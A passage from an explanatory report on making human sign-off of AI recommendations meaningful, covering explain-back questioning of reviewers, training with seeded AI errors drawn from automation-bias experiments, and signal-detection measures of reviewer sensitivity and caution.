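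*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) compared annotators with and without AI help on a subjective data-labelling task. Those with AI suggestions generally reported understanding the task better and being better able to explain the needs of the community concerned. But they did not fail basic checks of understanding at a significantly different rate, and the failure rate across all groups was 11.6%. The paper reasonably treats the lack of a significant difference as some reassurance that the AI had not done harm, but the checks may have been too easy to reveal either harm or improvement.

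Many studies measure only whether people feel they understand. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people looked at charts meant to show how an AI system had reached its outputs, with and without an explanation written by a language model. The explanations raised felt understanding by 0.35 points and trust by 0.26. Trust rose more than twice as much among people with a master's degree or higher as among those with less education. The experiment didn't test whether anyone understood the charts better, so such results don't prove that a company's reviewers understand the software.

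A better test is to ask people what the system would do in a new case. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people felt they understood an AI system after reading explanations of it, but predicted its decisions on new cases poorly.

### Repeating back before surgery

Patients and research volunteers are supposed to understand a consent form before they sign it, but many do not. *Informed consent*, a review of earlier studies, reports that volunteers adequately understood the aim of the research in 14 of 26 studies and the risks in 8 of 16. Yet in 12 of 15 studies, they were satisfied with the amount of information they had received.

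One remedy is to ask patients to repeat the main points in their own words, which doctors call repeat-back or teach-back. Seely, Higgs and colleagues (2022), in *The “teach-back” method improves surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, used role-play to study a consent discussion about gallbladder removal. In the ordinary version, the surgeon asks what questions the patient has, answers them and asks for consent. In their scripted teach-back version, the surgeon asks the patient to describe the risks, benefits and alternatives, then corrects any mistakes. The surgeon introduces this as a check on their own explanation, so that the patient doesn't feel examined. A supervisor could use the same approach with reviewers.

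The largest test here is a randomized trial by Fink and colleagues (2010), *Enhancement of Surgical Informed Consent by Addition of Repeat Back*. It enrolled 575 patients awaiting planned surgery at seven US Veterans Health Administration medical centers. All of them used a computer-based consent program, and about half also had to repeat back what they had learned. They then answered a questionnaire about their own procedure.

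| | Repeat-back | Standard consent |
|---|---|---|
| Average comprehension score, all patients | 71.4% | 68.2% |
| Average comprehension score, carotid artery surgery | 73.4% | 67.7% |

Repeat-back raised the overall score by 3.2 percentage points, a statistically significant but small gain, and took 2.6 minutes longer. The patients apparently didn't notice the gain. In *Patient perceptions of surgical informed consent*, Prochazka, Fink and colleagues (2014) reported that 69% of the repeat-back group and 67% of the others strongly agreed that the consent process was easy to understand.

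Patients in the repeat-back group could not sign until they had stated the key elements satisfactorily, but they still missed more than a quarter of the marks on the questionnaire. A reviewer who gives an acceptable explanation may also have large gaps in understanding, particularly if the questions cover only the main points.

The review *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* concludes that interactive methods appear to work better than other ways of informing patients, especially when they include feedback or teach-back. It also cites a 2021 survey in which only 17% of hospital residents in internal medicine said they routinely asked patients to explain their discharge plans. Staff may skip a useful check if it isn't required.

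The patients only had to repeat accurately what the surgeon said. Reviewers have a harder job because what the AI wrote may be wrong, so the questions have to make them check the evidence.

### Writing questions that require the evidence

In another invented case, a bank refuses home loans when an applicant's monthly debt payments, including the new loan, would exceed 40% of income. The bank does not count existing debts with ten or fewer payments left. An AI system recommends refusing an applicant who earns $5,000 a month. Its summary lists monthly payments of $1,650 on the new loan, $400 on a car loan and $150 on a credit card, for a total of $2,200, or 44% of income.

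The car loan statement shows that only four payments remain. The bank's rules exclude that loan, so the total is $1,800, or 36%, and the applicant is under the limit.

The bank could question its reviewer in several ways:

| | Question | What someone could answer from the AI's summary alone |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Do you understand why the bank should refuse this loan? | "Yes." |
| Slightly better | Why should the bank refuse this loan, in your own words? | "The payments would be too high for the applicant's income." |
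| Strong | Which existing debt would reverse the decision if it didn't count, and what in its statement shows whether it counts? | "The car loan," but nothing about the statement |

The strong question works because the reviewer can answer its second half only from the original document. It also leaves open whether the AI is right, whereas "Why should the bank refuse this loan?" encourages the reviewer to defend the recommendation.

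The bank can write similar questions for most decisions by asking which fact the decision most depends on, what change would reverse it, and what the strongest reason against it is. These questions need careful wording, because a reviewer can answer a vague one without opening the file.

When asked which fact the decision depends on, the reviewer should also say where they found it. An answer like "The car loan statement shows four payments left" names a source that a colleague can look up, while "Payments are 44% of income" only repeats the AI's conclusion.

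With a calculator and the AI's summary, a reviewer can work out that payments would have to fall by $200 a month, or income rise by $500, to reverse this refusal. A useful follow-up is to ask whether anything in the file could account for a change of that size. Leaving out the credit card would not be enough, because it would lower the payments by only $150. Leaving out the car loan would be enough, as would adding income the AI overlooked, such as a second job paying $500 a month.

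The strongest reason against a decision has to be specific to the case. "The applicant's circumstances might improve" would fit any refusal, so it shows nothing about this one. If a reviewer still thinks the bank should refuse, they should say why the best contrary evidence isn't enough. They might write, "The applicant has a second job, but the contract ends next month."

Some AI recommendations rest on a statistical score instead of a written rule. A reviewer can't recalculate the score, but the bank can change one fact in an old case and ask the reviewer whether the score would go up or down, as in Chromik's experiment. A correct prediction suggests that the reviewer understands how the system behaves, but it doesn't show that the score is accurate.

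An organization can test its questions first on colleagues who have seen only the AI's summary. If many of them answer a question correctly, a correct answer is weak evidence that a reviewer read the file. Suppose half of reviewers read the file and the rest read only the summary, and 90% of those who read the file answer correctly. If 60% of those who read only the summary also answer correctly, a correct answer raises the probability that the reviewer read the file from 50% to only 60%. If 10% of them do, it raises the probability to 90%.

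The questions also need to vary. If the bank always asks about the number of remaining payments, reviewers will learn to look up that number and may neglect everything else. Somebody has to check at least some answers against the files, or reviewers will soon notice that any answer is accepted.

If explain-back added 2.6 minutes per case, as repeat-back did in the surgical trial, a reviewer with 40 cases a day would spend 104 minutes a day on it. That is a good reason to reserve it for decisions that could do serious harm.

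### The STOC videos

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying a version of explain-back. It requires every paper submitted for its 2027 meeting to come with a video of an author explaining the work. The program committee's reason, given in *Explaining the New Policies*, is that AI tools have made it much easier to produce papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. The committee expects that people who produce papers this way often couldn't explain their result well or answer questions about it, and it doesn't want conference speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own papers.

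The video should last 20 to 30 minutes, according to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*. At least one author must appear in it and give the talk. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides and organize the presentation, but an AI may not deliver it. The authors should explain the key ideas, the main difficulties and how they overcame them. The video can't supply a proof missing from the paper. The conference treats a paper without a video as withdrawn.

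Reviewers don't have to watch the video of a talk, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. The rule is therefore stricter than it first appears, although an author can't know whether anyone will watch. STOC's public list shows 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. If the committee's 99 members split the videos evenly, with one viewer per video, each member would have between five and a half and eight and a half hours to watch.

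STOC's *Call for Papers* describes the committee's new policies as experiments and sets February 1, 2027 as the date authors will learn its decisions, so it is too early to say whether the videos help. The videos also have a different purpose from a reviewer's explanation. A proof can be correct even if its author doesn't understand it, and other people can check it. But when a bank relies on a reviewer to catch the AI's mistakes, the check depends partly on the reviewer's understanding.

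### Explanations written by AI

A STOC author could memorize a script that an AI wrote. A loan reviewer could avoid the work even more easily by pasting the bank's question and the file into a chatbot. Even if the answer were excellent and pointed out that the car loan doesn't count, it would only show what the chatbot found, and the reviewer would be signing for a check they had not made.

A ban on AI in the explanation field would be hard to enforce. Live questioning is a stronger defense. A colleague picks a case that the reviewer is about to sign, closes the AI tools, leaves the original documents open and asks the strong question. The colleague then changes a fact. For example, if the car loan had 14 payments left instead of four, it would count, the payments would come to 44% of income, and the bank should refuse. A reviewer who understands the case can work this out in seconds, while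 one who has memorized an explanation has to start thinking about the rule.

The bank doesn't need to question reviewers about every case. If it asks about a random 5%, someone who signs ten files without reading them has about a 40% chance of being asked about at least one. After 50 such files, the chance is 92%. Reviewers must still check every file, because the questioning only tests whether they do.

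None of the experiments above tested live questioning of people who review AI recommendations, so it may not work as well as this arithmetic suggests. The Maine deposition is at least encouraging, because Stephan's affidavits looked sound until Cox asked him which parts he knew to be true.

### Fluent mistakes and wordless expertise

A confident speaker can give a clear explanation of a wrong decision. In the loan case, a reviewer could explain why 44% is above 40% and never mention the four remaining payments. The person marking the answer should decide beforehand what it must contain and give no credit for style. For the loan, the answer must mention the car loan, the number of payments left and the rule about ten payments.

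Live questioning can also penalize people who understand the case but are nervous or working in a second language. Eleftheriou and colleagues allowed extra time for participants with weaker English. A bank could do the same and let reviewers point to the documents as they answer. Even with good marking, explain-back can't show whether a reviewer will notice an error on an ordinary working day, so organizations also need to place known mistakes among the cases (seeded errors).

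Some experts can judge correctly without being able to say exactly why, as when a radiologist sees that a shadow on a scan looks wrong. Asking them to explain could even make their judgment worse. In a 1990 experiment by the psychologists Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler, people who described a bank robber's face after watching a video were worse at identifying him later. A large replication published in 2014 also found the effect. The same may not be true of medical images, but having the radiologist record a judgment before explaining it takes little effort.

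The radiologist can also explain without producing a theory, by marking the area that worries them, choosing a similar image from past cases, or predicting what a follow-up scan should show if they are right. A colleague can examine the marked area straight away and check the prediction against the next scan.

This is less satisfactory when an interviewer vaguely senses that a candidate lacks leadership qualities, since no later scan will show whether the interviewer was right. The interviewer should at least be able to describe something the candidate said or did. If they can't, the employer should have a second interviewer judge the candidate independently before rejecting them, because the candidate has no way to contest the first interviewer's feeling.

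## Training reviewers to find errors

A reviewer who can explain a decision well when a colleague asks may still miss an error when nobody is asking. Most organizations would try to fix that with training, but researchers disagree about how much training can do. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, and that simple practice does not cure complacency, the habit of checking an automated system too little because it usually works. But Manzey's research group in Berlin had published experiments in which people made fewer of these mistakes after seeing the automation fail.

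Other summaries of the evidence are just as divided. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that attempts to counter the bias, including exposure to failures, have had little success. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, describes a flight-simulator experiment in which researchers told some participants about automation bias and encouraged them to verify the system. Those participants did better than the control group.

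The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because training can reduce a bias without preventing it. The kind of training also matters. In the Berlin experiments, letting people see a system fail had much more effect than warning them that it might.

### Missed alarms on a simulated spacecraft

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) recruited 24 engineering students to supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. The system normally kept the cabin's oxygen, pressure and temperature in range by itself, but occasionally a valve leaked or a sensor broke. When that happened, a software aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair.

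The students could check both themselves by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and a graph of the previous four minutes, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. They also had to write down a reading every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared, so they could not give the life-support system their full attention.

On the first day, the students spent four hours learning to find and manage faults without the aid. On the second day they learned to use it, and the researchers warned everyone that it might fail and told them to cross-check it. Half the students then practiced with an aid that handled all ten faults correctly, while the other half used one that raised no alarm for two of the ten. This second group kept a list of the faults they noticed, and after each 20-minute practice unit the experimenter told them how well they had done.

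The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, did not respond to the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last one.

| | Warned only | Warned and exposed to missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the first unflagged fault | 80% | 18% |
| Missed the second unflagged fault | 22% | 18% |

Most of the students who received only the warning missed the first unflagged fault, so the warning clearly wasn't enough. After experiencing that failure, they did almost as well as the other group on the second fault. One real miss had taught them roughly what the training had taught the others. Learning this way does little harm in a simulator, but in a benefits office the miss would harm a claimant.

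The groups were very small. The percentages for the first unflagged fault represent eight of ten students in one group and two of eleven in the other. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the true effect could be much smaller.

The training taught students not to rely on the alarm, but it did not protect them from the false diagnosis at the end. About 74% of students followed that diagnosis, in nearly equal proportions in the two groups.

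### The verification score

To find out why, Bahner and colleagues measured how thoroughly each student checked the aid's diagnoses. For every fault, they listed the readings someone would need in order to confirm or refute the diagnosis, then counted how many of those the student had opened before ordering the repair:

verification score = relevant items checked ÷ items needed

A score of 0 means the student accepted the diagnosis without checking, and a score of 1 means they looked at everything they needed. The average over the first nine faults was 0.60, with no difference between the groups.

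But on those nine faults, when the aid was still always right, the students who later caught the false diagnosis had averaged 0.89, and those who later followed it had averaged 0.49. How carefully people check correct recommendations may therefore indicate who will catch a wrong one, and an organization could measure that before anything goes wrong. However, abler students may have both checked more and diagnosed better, in which case making everyone check more would help less than the gap suggests.

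The score is easy to adapt to paperwork. In the benefit case, a reviewer needs at least four items to test the claim that monthly earnings are £1,240: the name on the payslip, the gross pay, the dates of the pay period and the conversion rule. A reviewer who checks only the name and the pay scores 0.5. One who also checks the conversion rule scores 0.75 but still misses the error, because they haven't checked the dates. The score weights these items equally, so an office that uses it should report separately whether the reviewer checked the items that could reverse the decision.

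A perfect score doesn't guarantee a good decision either. About a fifth of the students who followed the false diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to refute it.

### Learning from false diagnoses

Bahner and colleagues summarize an earlier, complementary experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, in which the aid gave some students false diagnoses during training. These students later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been warned. But when the aid reported no fault, they monitored the system no more closely than the others.

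People seem to learn lessons specific to the failure they experience. Bahner and colleagues consider this desirable, because an aid can be good at one job and bad at another, and people should trust it differently for each. Trainees therefore have to see every function of the system fail. A caseworker who has practiced only on wrong refusals may learn to check refusals carefully and still assume that an unflagged file is fine.

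How finely to divide the failures is less certain. The Berlin experiments distinguish only between missed alarms and false diagnoses, so they don't show whether a reviewer who has caught a misread pay period will be any better at catching a misread expense refund.

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) provides the best evidence that a single failure can help. The researchers gave 88 engineering students a newer version of the task, in which the aid carried out the repair once the student confirmed its diagnosis. For half the students, the aid's first diagnosis of the session was wrong. It then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses before another wrong one.

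Nine of the 44 students who had not seen an earlier failure (20.4%) followed the aid's false diagnosis at the end, compared with two of the 44 who had (4.5%). Whether the aid had been right five or 20 times in between made no significant difference.

A training course could copy two features of this experiment. Every student first had to pass a 45-minute test of finding faults without the aid. Students also found out about their mistakes almost immediately, because the alarm stayed red after a wrong repair.

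### Looking without seeing

Reichenbach and colleagues also investigated why 11 students had followed the final false diagnosis. Six had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had, so the researchers asked them what the readings had shown. Four could not correctly say, including three who reported that the nitrogen flow had been normal although they had just looked at a reading well below normal. The fifth remembered the contradictory evidence but had followed the aid anyway, and he could not clearly explain why.

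Of the 77 students who rejected the false diagnosis, all but four could recall every reading they had checked. The numbers are small, but trainers may do better to ask reviewers what a document showed than whether they opened it.

The three explanations call for different help. A trainee who never opened the payslip needs to practice working out which documents could reverse the decision. If the trainee opened it but didn't take in the dates, the trainer can require them to write down the pay period before deciding. A trainee who read "six weeks" correctly and still deferred to the AI needs practice in disagreeing with it and realistic information about how often it is wrong.

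### Doctors with 20 hours of AI training

The Berlin students worked with a simple aid in a simulator. The most relevant trial for AI systems that write fluent prose comes from Pakistan. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) enrolled 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course covering what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

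Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual medical resources. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the others, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients. Three physicians who did not know the group assignments then scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

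| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The 95% interval for the loss in reasoning score runs from 8.3 to 19.7 points, and even the low end is serious. The average also includes the three cases with unaltered advice. If the errors did not lower scores on those, the physicians lost an average of about 28 points on the other three. Some physicians may not have read the bad advice, since about 70% of those in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

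The trial shows that automation bias can persist after 20 hours of training. It can't show whether the training helped, because every physician had taken the course. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or more. The 2026 trial of warning lights has the same limitation, since all its participants had also been trained in AI. To measure a course's effect, researchers would have to randomly assign physicians to take it or remain untrained, then give both groups the same mixture of good and bad advice.

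As the paper describes it, the physicians' course also resembles the warning in Berlin more than the practice with failures. It taught physicians to evaluate AI output critically, which is different from having them miss a dangerous diagnosis and then showing them what they missed. The disappointing result is therefore weak evidence against training with realistic errors.

### What short courses measure

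Hospitals and medical schools have begun to teach these skills in much less than 20 hours. *Beyond the Black Box* (Stephenson, Daum and colleagues, 2026) describes a 30-minute workshop for internal medicine residents at the Mayo Clinic. Residents spend ten minutes learning about the limitations of AI and how to write prompts, then ten minutes asking a language model of their choice about a fictional patient and comparing answers in groups of two or three. The instructor then teaches them to test whether an answer stays consistent, verify it against guidelines or research, and decide whether it suits the patient. They should do more checking when a mistake would be more dangerous.

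Having residents compare the tools' answers before hearing the method is a good idea, because they see the disagreement for themselves. But consistency is the weakest of the three checks, since a model can misread a document the same way every time.

Stephenson and colleagues evaluated the workshop with anonymous surveys. The share of residents who felt confident that they could critically appraise AI output rose from 60.4% before the workshop to 79.5% after it. Concern about inaccurate predictions also rose, from 69.8% to 88.6%. About 90% of those who rated the session gave it four or five out of five.

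The residents had become more confident and more worried, which may be a healthy combination, but nobody tested whether they had become better at finding errors, then or later. Only 53 of the 72 eligible residents answered the first survey and 44 the second, and the researchers couldn't match each resident's answers across the two, so some of the change may reflect who chose to respond. Each resident also chose their own AI tool, which is realistic but makes it hard to give everyone the same error and count who catches it.

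In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on AI, then a diagnostic case. The students ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted an AI chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Overall the AI helped, especially the students who had done worst without it.

The researchers also asked each student how much the AI had influenced them. Students whose accuracy improved and students whose accuracy worsened both rated the AI as more influential than those whose accuracy stayed the same. They apparently knew that the AI had changed their minds but not whether the change was for the better. This is a strong argument for feedback, because students who have been misled will not discover it by introspection.

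The exercise had no comparison group that skipped the lecture, so it can't show whether the lecture helped. But recording students' answers before and after they see the AI's advice lets the instructor show each student exactly where the advice helped and where it misled them.

### A training program

No trial described here tests a complete program for people who sign off on AI recommendations. The plan below combines the parts with the best evidence, though most of that evidence comes from students in simulators. Organizations that adopt the plan should treat it as a reasonable starting point and measure the results.

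**Practice without the AI.** Trainees should begin by deciding cases themselves from the original documents. A reviewer who can't convert six weeks' pay into a monthly figure can't tell when the AI has got it wrong. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, tested software that highlights signs of autism in children's medical records and suggests a diagnosis. When the suggestion was wrong, fully trained clinicians were right 66.67% of the time and clinicians still in training were never right. The published percentages imply that these results rest on only six decisions by the first group and four by the second. They are consistent with the larger mammography experiment, in which experienced readers were less affected by the AI's errors but were still affected.

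The office should test this unaided skill before it introduces the AI, as Reichenbach and colleagues did. Reviewers also need to keep practicing it. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Ultrasound* warns that doctors may lose manual skills as software takes over more of the work, and recommends training to maintain them. An office could have each reviewer decide a few cases a month without the AI.

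Next, trainees review cases with the AI's recommendations, some of which are wrong. The errors are realistic and of every kind. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends much the same training for doctors, including simulations with intentionally wrong AI advice and an independent first assessment, but does not test the combination.

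The best source of errors is the AI's own record, including successful appeals and mistakes that colleagues have caught. A trainer who invents errors may make them too obvious. For the benefits office, the set might look like this:

| What the AI does | Practice case | Where the reviewer can find the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Misreads a document | It treats six weeks' pay as monthly pay | The dates on the payslip |
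| Fails to raise a warning | It does not flag a bank statement that belongs to another claimant with the same name | The address and account number |
| Applies the wrong rule | It uses last year's earnings limit | The current rulebook |
| Leaves out evidence | Its summary omits a letter saying that the job has ended | The letter in the file |
| Gets an odd-looking case right | It recommends continuing the benefit despite a payslip for £1,240 | The dates on the payslip, which show six weeks |

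The case that looks odd but is correct matters as much as the others. Without it, trainees could do well by rejecting anything suspicious, and they would learn to do the same at work.

The set also needs updating as the AI changes. Stephenson and colleagues noticed that one of the tools in their workshop gave more consistent answers over the months, which made it harder to find cases that showed its limitations. Reviewers trained on errors from last year's system may look for mistakes the current system no longer makes instead of its new ones.

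**Feedback on each miss.** The trainer should discuss a missed error soon afterward, with the document open. The trainer can point to the dates on the payslip and ask whether the trainee didn't look at them, didn't take them in, or noticed them and trusted the AI anyway. This is more useful than a score such as seven out of ten, from which the trainee learns little about what to do differently. The trainer should discuss wrongly rejected recommendations in the same way.

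Trainees then take a test in which they review new cases at the speed the job requires, without knowing which ones contain errors. To pass, they have to stop most of the wrong recommendations and let most of the correct ones through. The test needs enough wrong recommendations to limit the role of luck, which would be much larger with only two or three. If there are ten and the pass mark is eight, someone who normally catches 90% has a 93% chance of reaching the mark, and someone who normally catches 60% has a 17% chance. Trainees who fail should get more practice and not sign alone until they pass.

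### How quickly the effect may fade

In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, an early failure sharply reduced students' trust in the aid, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. These students checked more thoroughly for the whole session, even after their trust recovered. They opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% among students who had not seen a failure.

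This result is encouraging because it suggests that a reviewer can regain trust in a good system without losing the habit of checking it. But the session lasted two hours, and a reviewer may use the same system for years. None of the experiments described here followed anyone for even a month after training.

The effect of training will probably fade somewhat. Reichenbach and colleagues describe a loop in which people see the aid succeed, put less effort into checking, suffer no bad consequences and so check even less. A reviewer who misses an error and never hears about it goes through the same loop, because to them the AI seems to have been right again.

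The loop is likely to be stronger when the AI is more accurate. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* notes that highly accurate automation increases the bias, leaving clinicians less able to detect the failures that remain. If 5% of the AI's recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who handles 40 cases a day encounters two errors a day on average. If one in 1,000 is wrong, the same reviewer encounters one every 25 working days on average. A reviewer who catches only 40% of errors would then notice one about every 12 weeks, and in the meantime would have little reason to think checking was worthwhile.

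Organizations therefore need to keep giving reviewers practice with AI failures, and to do so more deliberately as the AI improves. The evidence doesn't support any particular interval between sessions. An office could start with a short session every three months, compare each reviewer's results with their original test, and hold sessions more often if the results have slipped. It should also hold a session whenever the supplier substantially changes the system, because reviewers' experience of the old version may no longer apply.

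### Too much distrust

Training people on an AI's failures could also make them reject its good advice. Leroy and colleagues note that some researchers have documented "algorithm aversion," a preference for human decisions even when an algorithm's are better, though other studies have found that non-experts prefer the algorithm's decisions.

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports another trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan. In it, 58 physicians worked through up to six cases, some with access to a language model and some with conventional resources only. Those with the model scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points, and they took about the same time per case. A course that made physicians too distrustful to use the model would lose much of that gain. The model alone scored 11.5 points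 higher than the physicians who could consult it, so even they were not getting its full benefit.

The Berlin experiments can't show whether training with failures causes this problem, because neither paper reports how often students rejected correct diagnoses. In the 2010 experiment, at least, students who had seen an early failure did not take significantly longer than the others to check the aid's diagnoses.

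An organization should measure both how many wrong recommendations reviewers accept and how many correct ones they reject. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. Before training, reviewers reject 20 of the wrong ones and 19 of the 950 correct ones. After training, they reject 40 of the wrong ones but also 57 of the correct ones.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
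| Wrong recommendations that reviewers let through | 30 | 10 |
| Correct recommendations that reviewers reject | 19 | 57 |
| Total wrong decisions | 49 | 67 |

The reviewers catch twice as many errors but make more wrong decisions overall. The training stops them from accepting 20 wrong recommendations but leads them to reject 38 correct ones, so it does more good than harm if accepting a wrong recommendation is more than 1.9 times as bad as rejecting a correct one. That may well be true in cancer screening, where a wrongful rejection may only mean another scan, but it is less likely when each rejection delays someone's rent money.

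If half the practice cases contain errors, trainers should tell trainees that the real figure is closer to one in 20. Otherwise, trainees will expect far too many errors in real work. The final test should use a more realistic mix if there is time for enough cases. Trainees should also learn to investigate when they suspect an error, and to accept the AI's figure if the documents support it.

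## Measuring whether attestations are meaningful

Trainees who pass the final test can find errors when they know they are being tested. Their employer also needs to know whether they still find errors six months later, with a full queue and no examiner. Software can easily record how often each reviewer agrees with the AI, but that figure is very weak evidence of whether the reviewer is checking the AI's work.

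### Why agreement rates say little

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and three reviewers each decide which to sign. The first signs everything. The second is careful and rejects 80% of the wrong recommendations (the catch rate) and 1% of the correct ones (the false alarm rate). The third is careless and rejects 26 recommendations at random to appear diligent.

| | Signs everything | Checks carefully | Rejects 26 at random |
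|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations stopped (of 20) | 0 | 16 | 0 or 1 |
| Correct recommendations rejected (of 980) | 0 | about 10 | about 25 |
| Right decisions | 98.0% | 98.6% | 95.5% |
| Agreement with the AI | 100% | 97.4% | 97.4% |

The careful reviewer stops 16 wrong decisions but is right only 0.6 percentage points more often than the one who signs everything, because accuracy depends mostly on the 980 correct recommendations. The agreement rate is even less informative because it is the same for the careful reviewer and the one who rejects at random. Both would meet a target such as "disagree with the AI at least 2% of the time."

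Some researchers have measured people's reliance on AI without distinguishing accepting wrong advice from rejecting correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how experiments measure reliance, excluded several studies that had recorded only accuracy, agreement with the AI or changes of mind. It kept 22 that could distinguish the two errors. Twenty of the 22 tested novices, so researchers have had little practice measuring either error among professionals.

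An office should recheck some signed decisions at random to look for missed errors, but this is slow when errors are rare. The careful reviewer signed 974 recommendations, including four wrong ones. A colleague who rechecks 100 of the 974 has about a 65% chance of finding none of the four. With seeded errors, the office knows where the mistakes are and can count how many the reviewer catches.

### Sensitivity and caution

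Signal detection theory, which psychologists adapted from work on radar in the 1950s, separates how well someone can tell wrong recommendations from correct ones and how readily they reject. It assumes that every recommendation arouses some degree of suspicion, that wrong ones arouse more on average, and that the reviewer rejects whenever the suspicion passes a threshold. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the standard formulas, where *H* is the catch rate and *F* is the false alarm rate:

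- sensitivity: *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- criterion: *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50% into 0, 80% into 0.84 and 1% into −2.33. For the careful reviewer:

- *d*′ = 0.84 − (−2.33) ≈ 3.2
- *c* = −½ × (0.84 − 2.33) ≈ 0.74

A *d*′ of 3.2 means that this reviewer is, on average, 3.2 standard deviations more suspicious of wrong recommendations than of correct ones, and so seldom confuses them. Someone who rejects at random has a *d*′ of 0. A *c* of 0.74 means that the reviewer's threshold is 0.74 standard deviations above the midpoint between the two averages, so the reviewer needs fairly strong evidence to reject a recommendation. With the same sensitivity and a *c* of 0, the reviewer would catch 94% of the errors but also reject about 6% of the correct recommendations,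 or 55 of the 980.

The best threshold depends on how rare errors are and how much harm they do. If missing an error is *r* times as bad as rejecting a correct recommendation, and there are 49 correct recommendations for every wrong one, the theory puts the best threshold at:

*c* = ln(49 ÷ *r*) ÷ *d*′

The careful reviewer's threshold of 0.74 is right if a missed error is about 4.7 times as bad as a false alarm. If a missed error is 20 times as bad, the threshold should drop to about 0.28. The reviewer would then catch 90% of the errors and reject 3% of the correct recommendations.

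Real reviewers can be much less sensitive than this. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and had a false alarm rate of 10%, which gives a *d*′ of about 1.1 and a *c* of about 0.72. They were about as reluctant to object as the careful reviewer but far worse at telling good ratings from bad. Urging them to be more vigilant would not help much, because with the same sensitivity they would have to reject about 39% of the correct ratings to catch 80% of the errors. They would need more skill or better evidence to catch that many errors without rejecting so many correct ratings.

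A reviewer can have a low *d*′ because they lack access to the information they need. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which also treats oversight as signal detection, distinguishes whether the relevant cues are accessible from whether the person can detect them. If the file contains only a cropped payslip without dates, even an excellent reviewer cannot see that the payslip covers six weeks.

The design of the screen can also move the threshold without affecting accuracy. Benk and Miller asked 290 people to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some had no AI, some saw recommendations that were right 70% of the time, and some explored the evidence with AI tools but got no recommendation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before saying the theme was present, especially when the recommendation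 came with an explanation. People who knew more about the task were more sensitive but shifted their thresholds just as much. The participants were members of the public doing word puzzles, so this is only weak evidence about professionals. Still, an office that changes its software should compare both *d*′ and *c* before and after, because the kinds of mistakes people make could change even if accuracy doesn't.

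Anyone comparing published values of *c* should check what the researchers counted as a hit. Here a hit is rejecting a wrong recommendation, so a positive *c* means the reviewer leans toward signing. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a positive value means the person leans toward rejecting the AI's advice. The formulas also give no finite answer when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, as happens when someone signs everything. An office should therefore always report the two raw rates as well.

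### How to build, hide and remove seeded errors

The safest starting point is a copy of a closed case whose correct answer two people have confirmed. The office changes the AI's recommendation and summary but leaves the source documents alone, so the file still contains everything a reviewer needs to catch the mistake. In the benefit case, the AI's summary would give monthly earnings of £1,240, while the payslip would still show a six-week pay period.

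A list of error types helps the office avoid planting the same mistake repeatedly. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), a test of AI systems that review research, the author drew up 62 categories of error and inserted 100 errors into ten psychology papers. Some errors were made by altering a clause and others by deleting text, such as a sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure. An office can start from the error types in its training set. But ten errors per file would be too many, because a reviewer who found two would guess the case was a test.

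Someone also has to confirm that each planted error is an error. *Tampered ML* (2026), which tests whether AI models can find flaws in machine-learning experiments, used human reviewers to do this. They saw the original and altered designs side by side, chose the sounder one, and only then learned what the flaw was and rated it valid, ambiguous or invalid. An office could do the same with two versions of a recommendation. It should discard errors rated ambiguous, since a reviewer who signs an arguable decision may not have missed anything.

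Seeded errors measure only the catch rate. To measure the false alarm rate, a colleague can check every case the reviewer rejected, which is only 26 in 1,000 for the careful reviewer. The office can also seed a few correct recommendations that look odd, as in the training set.

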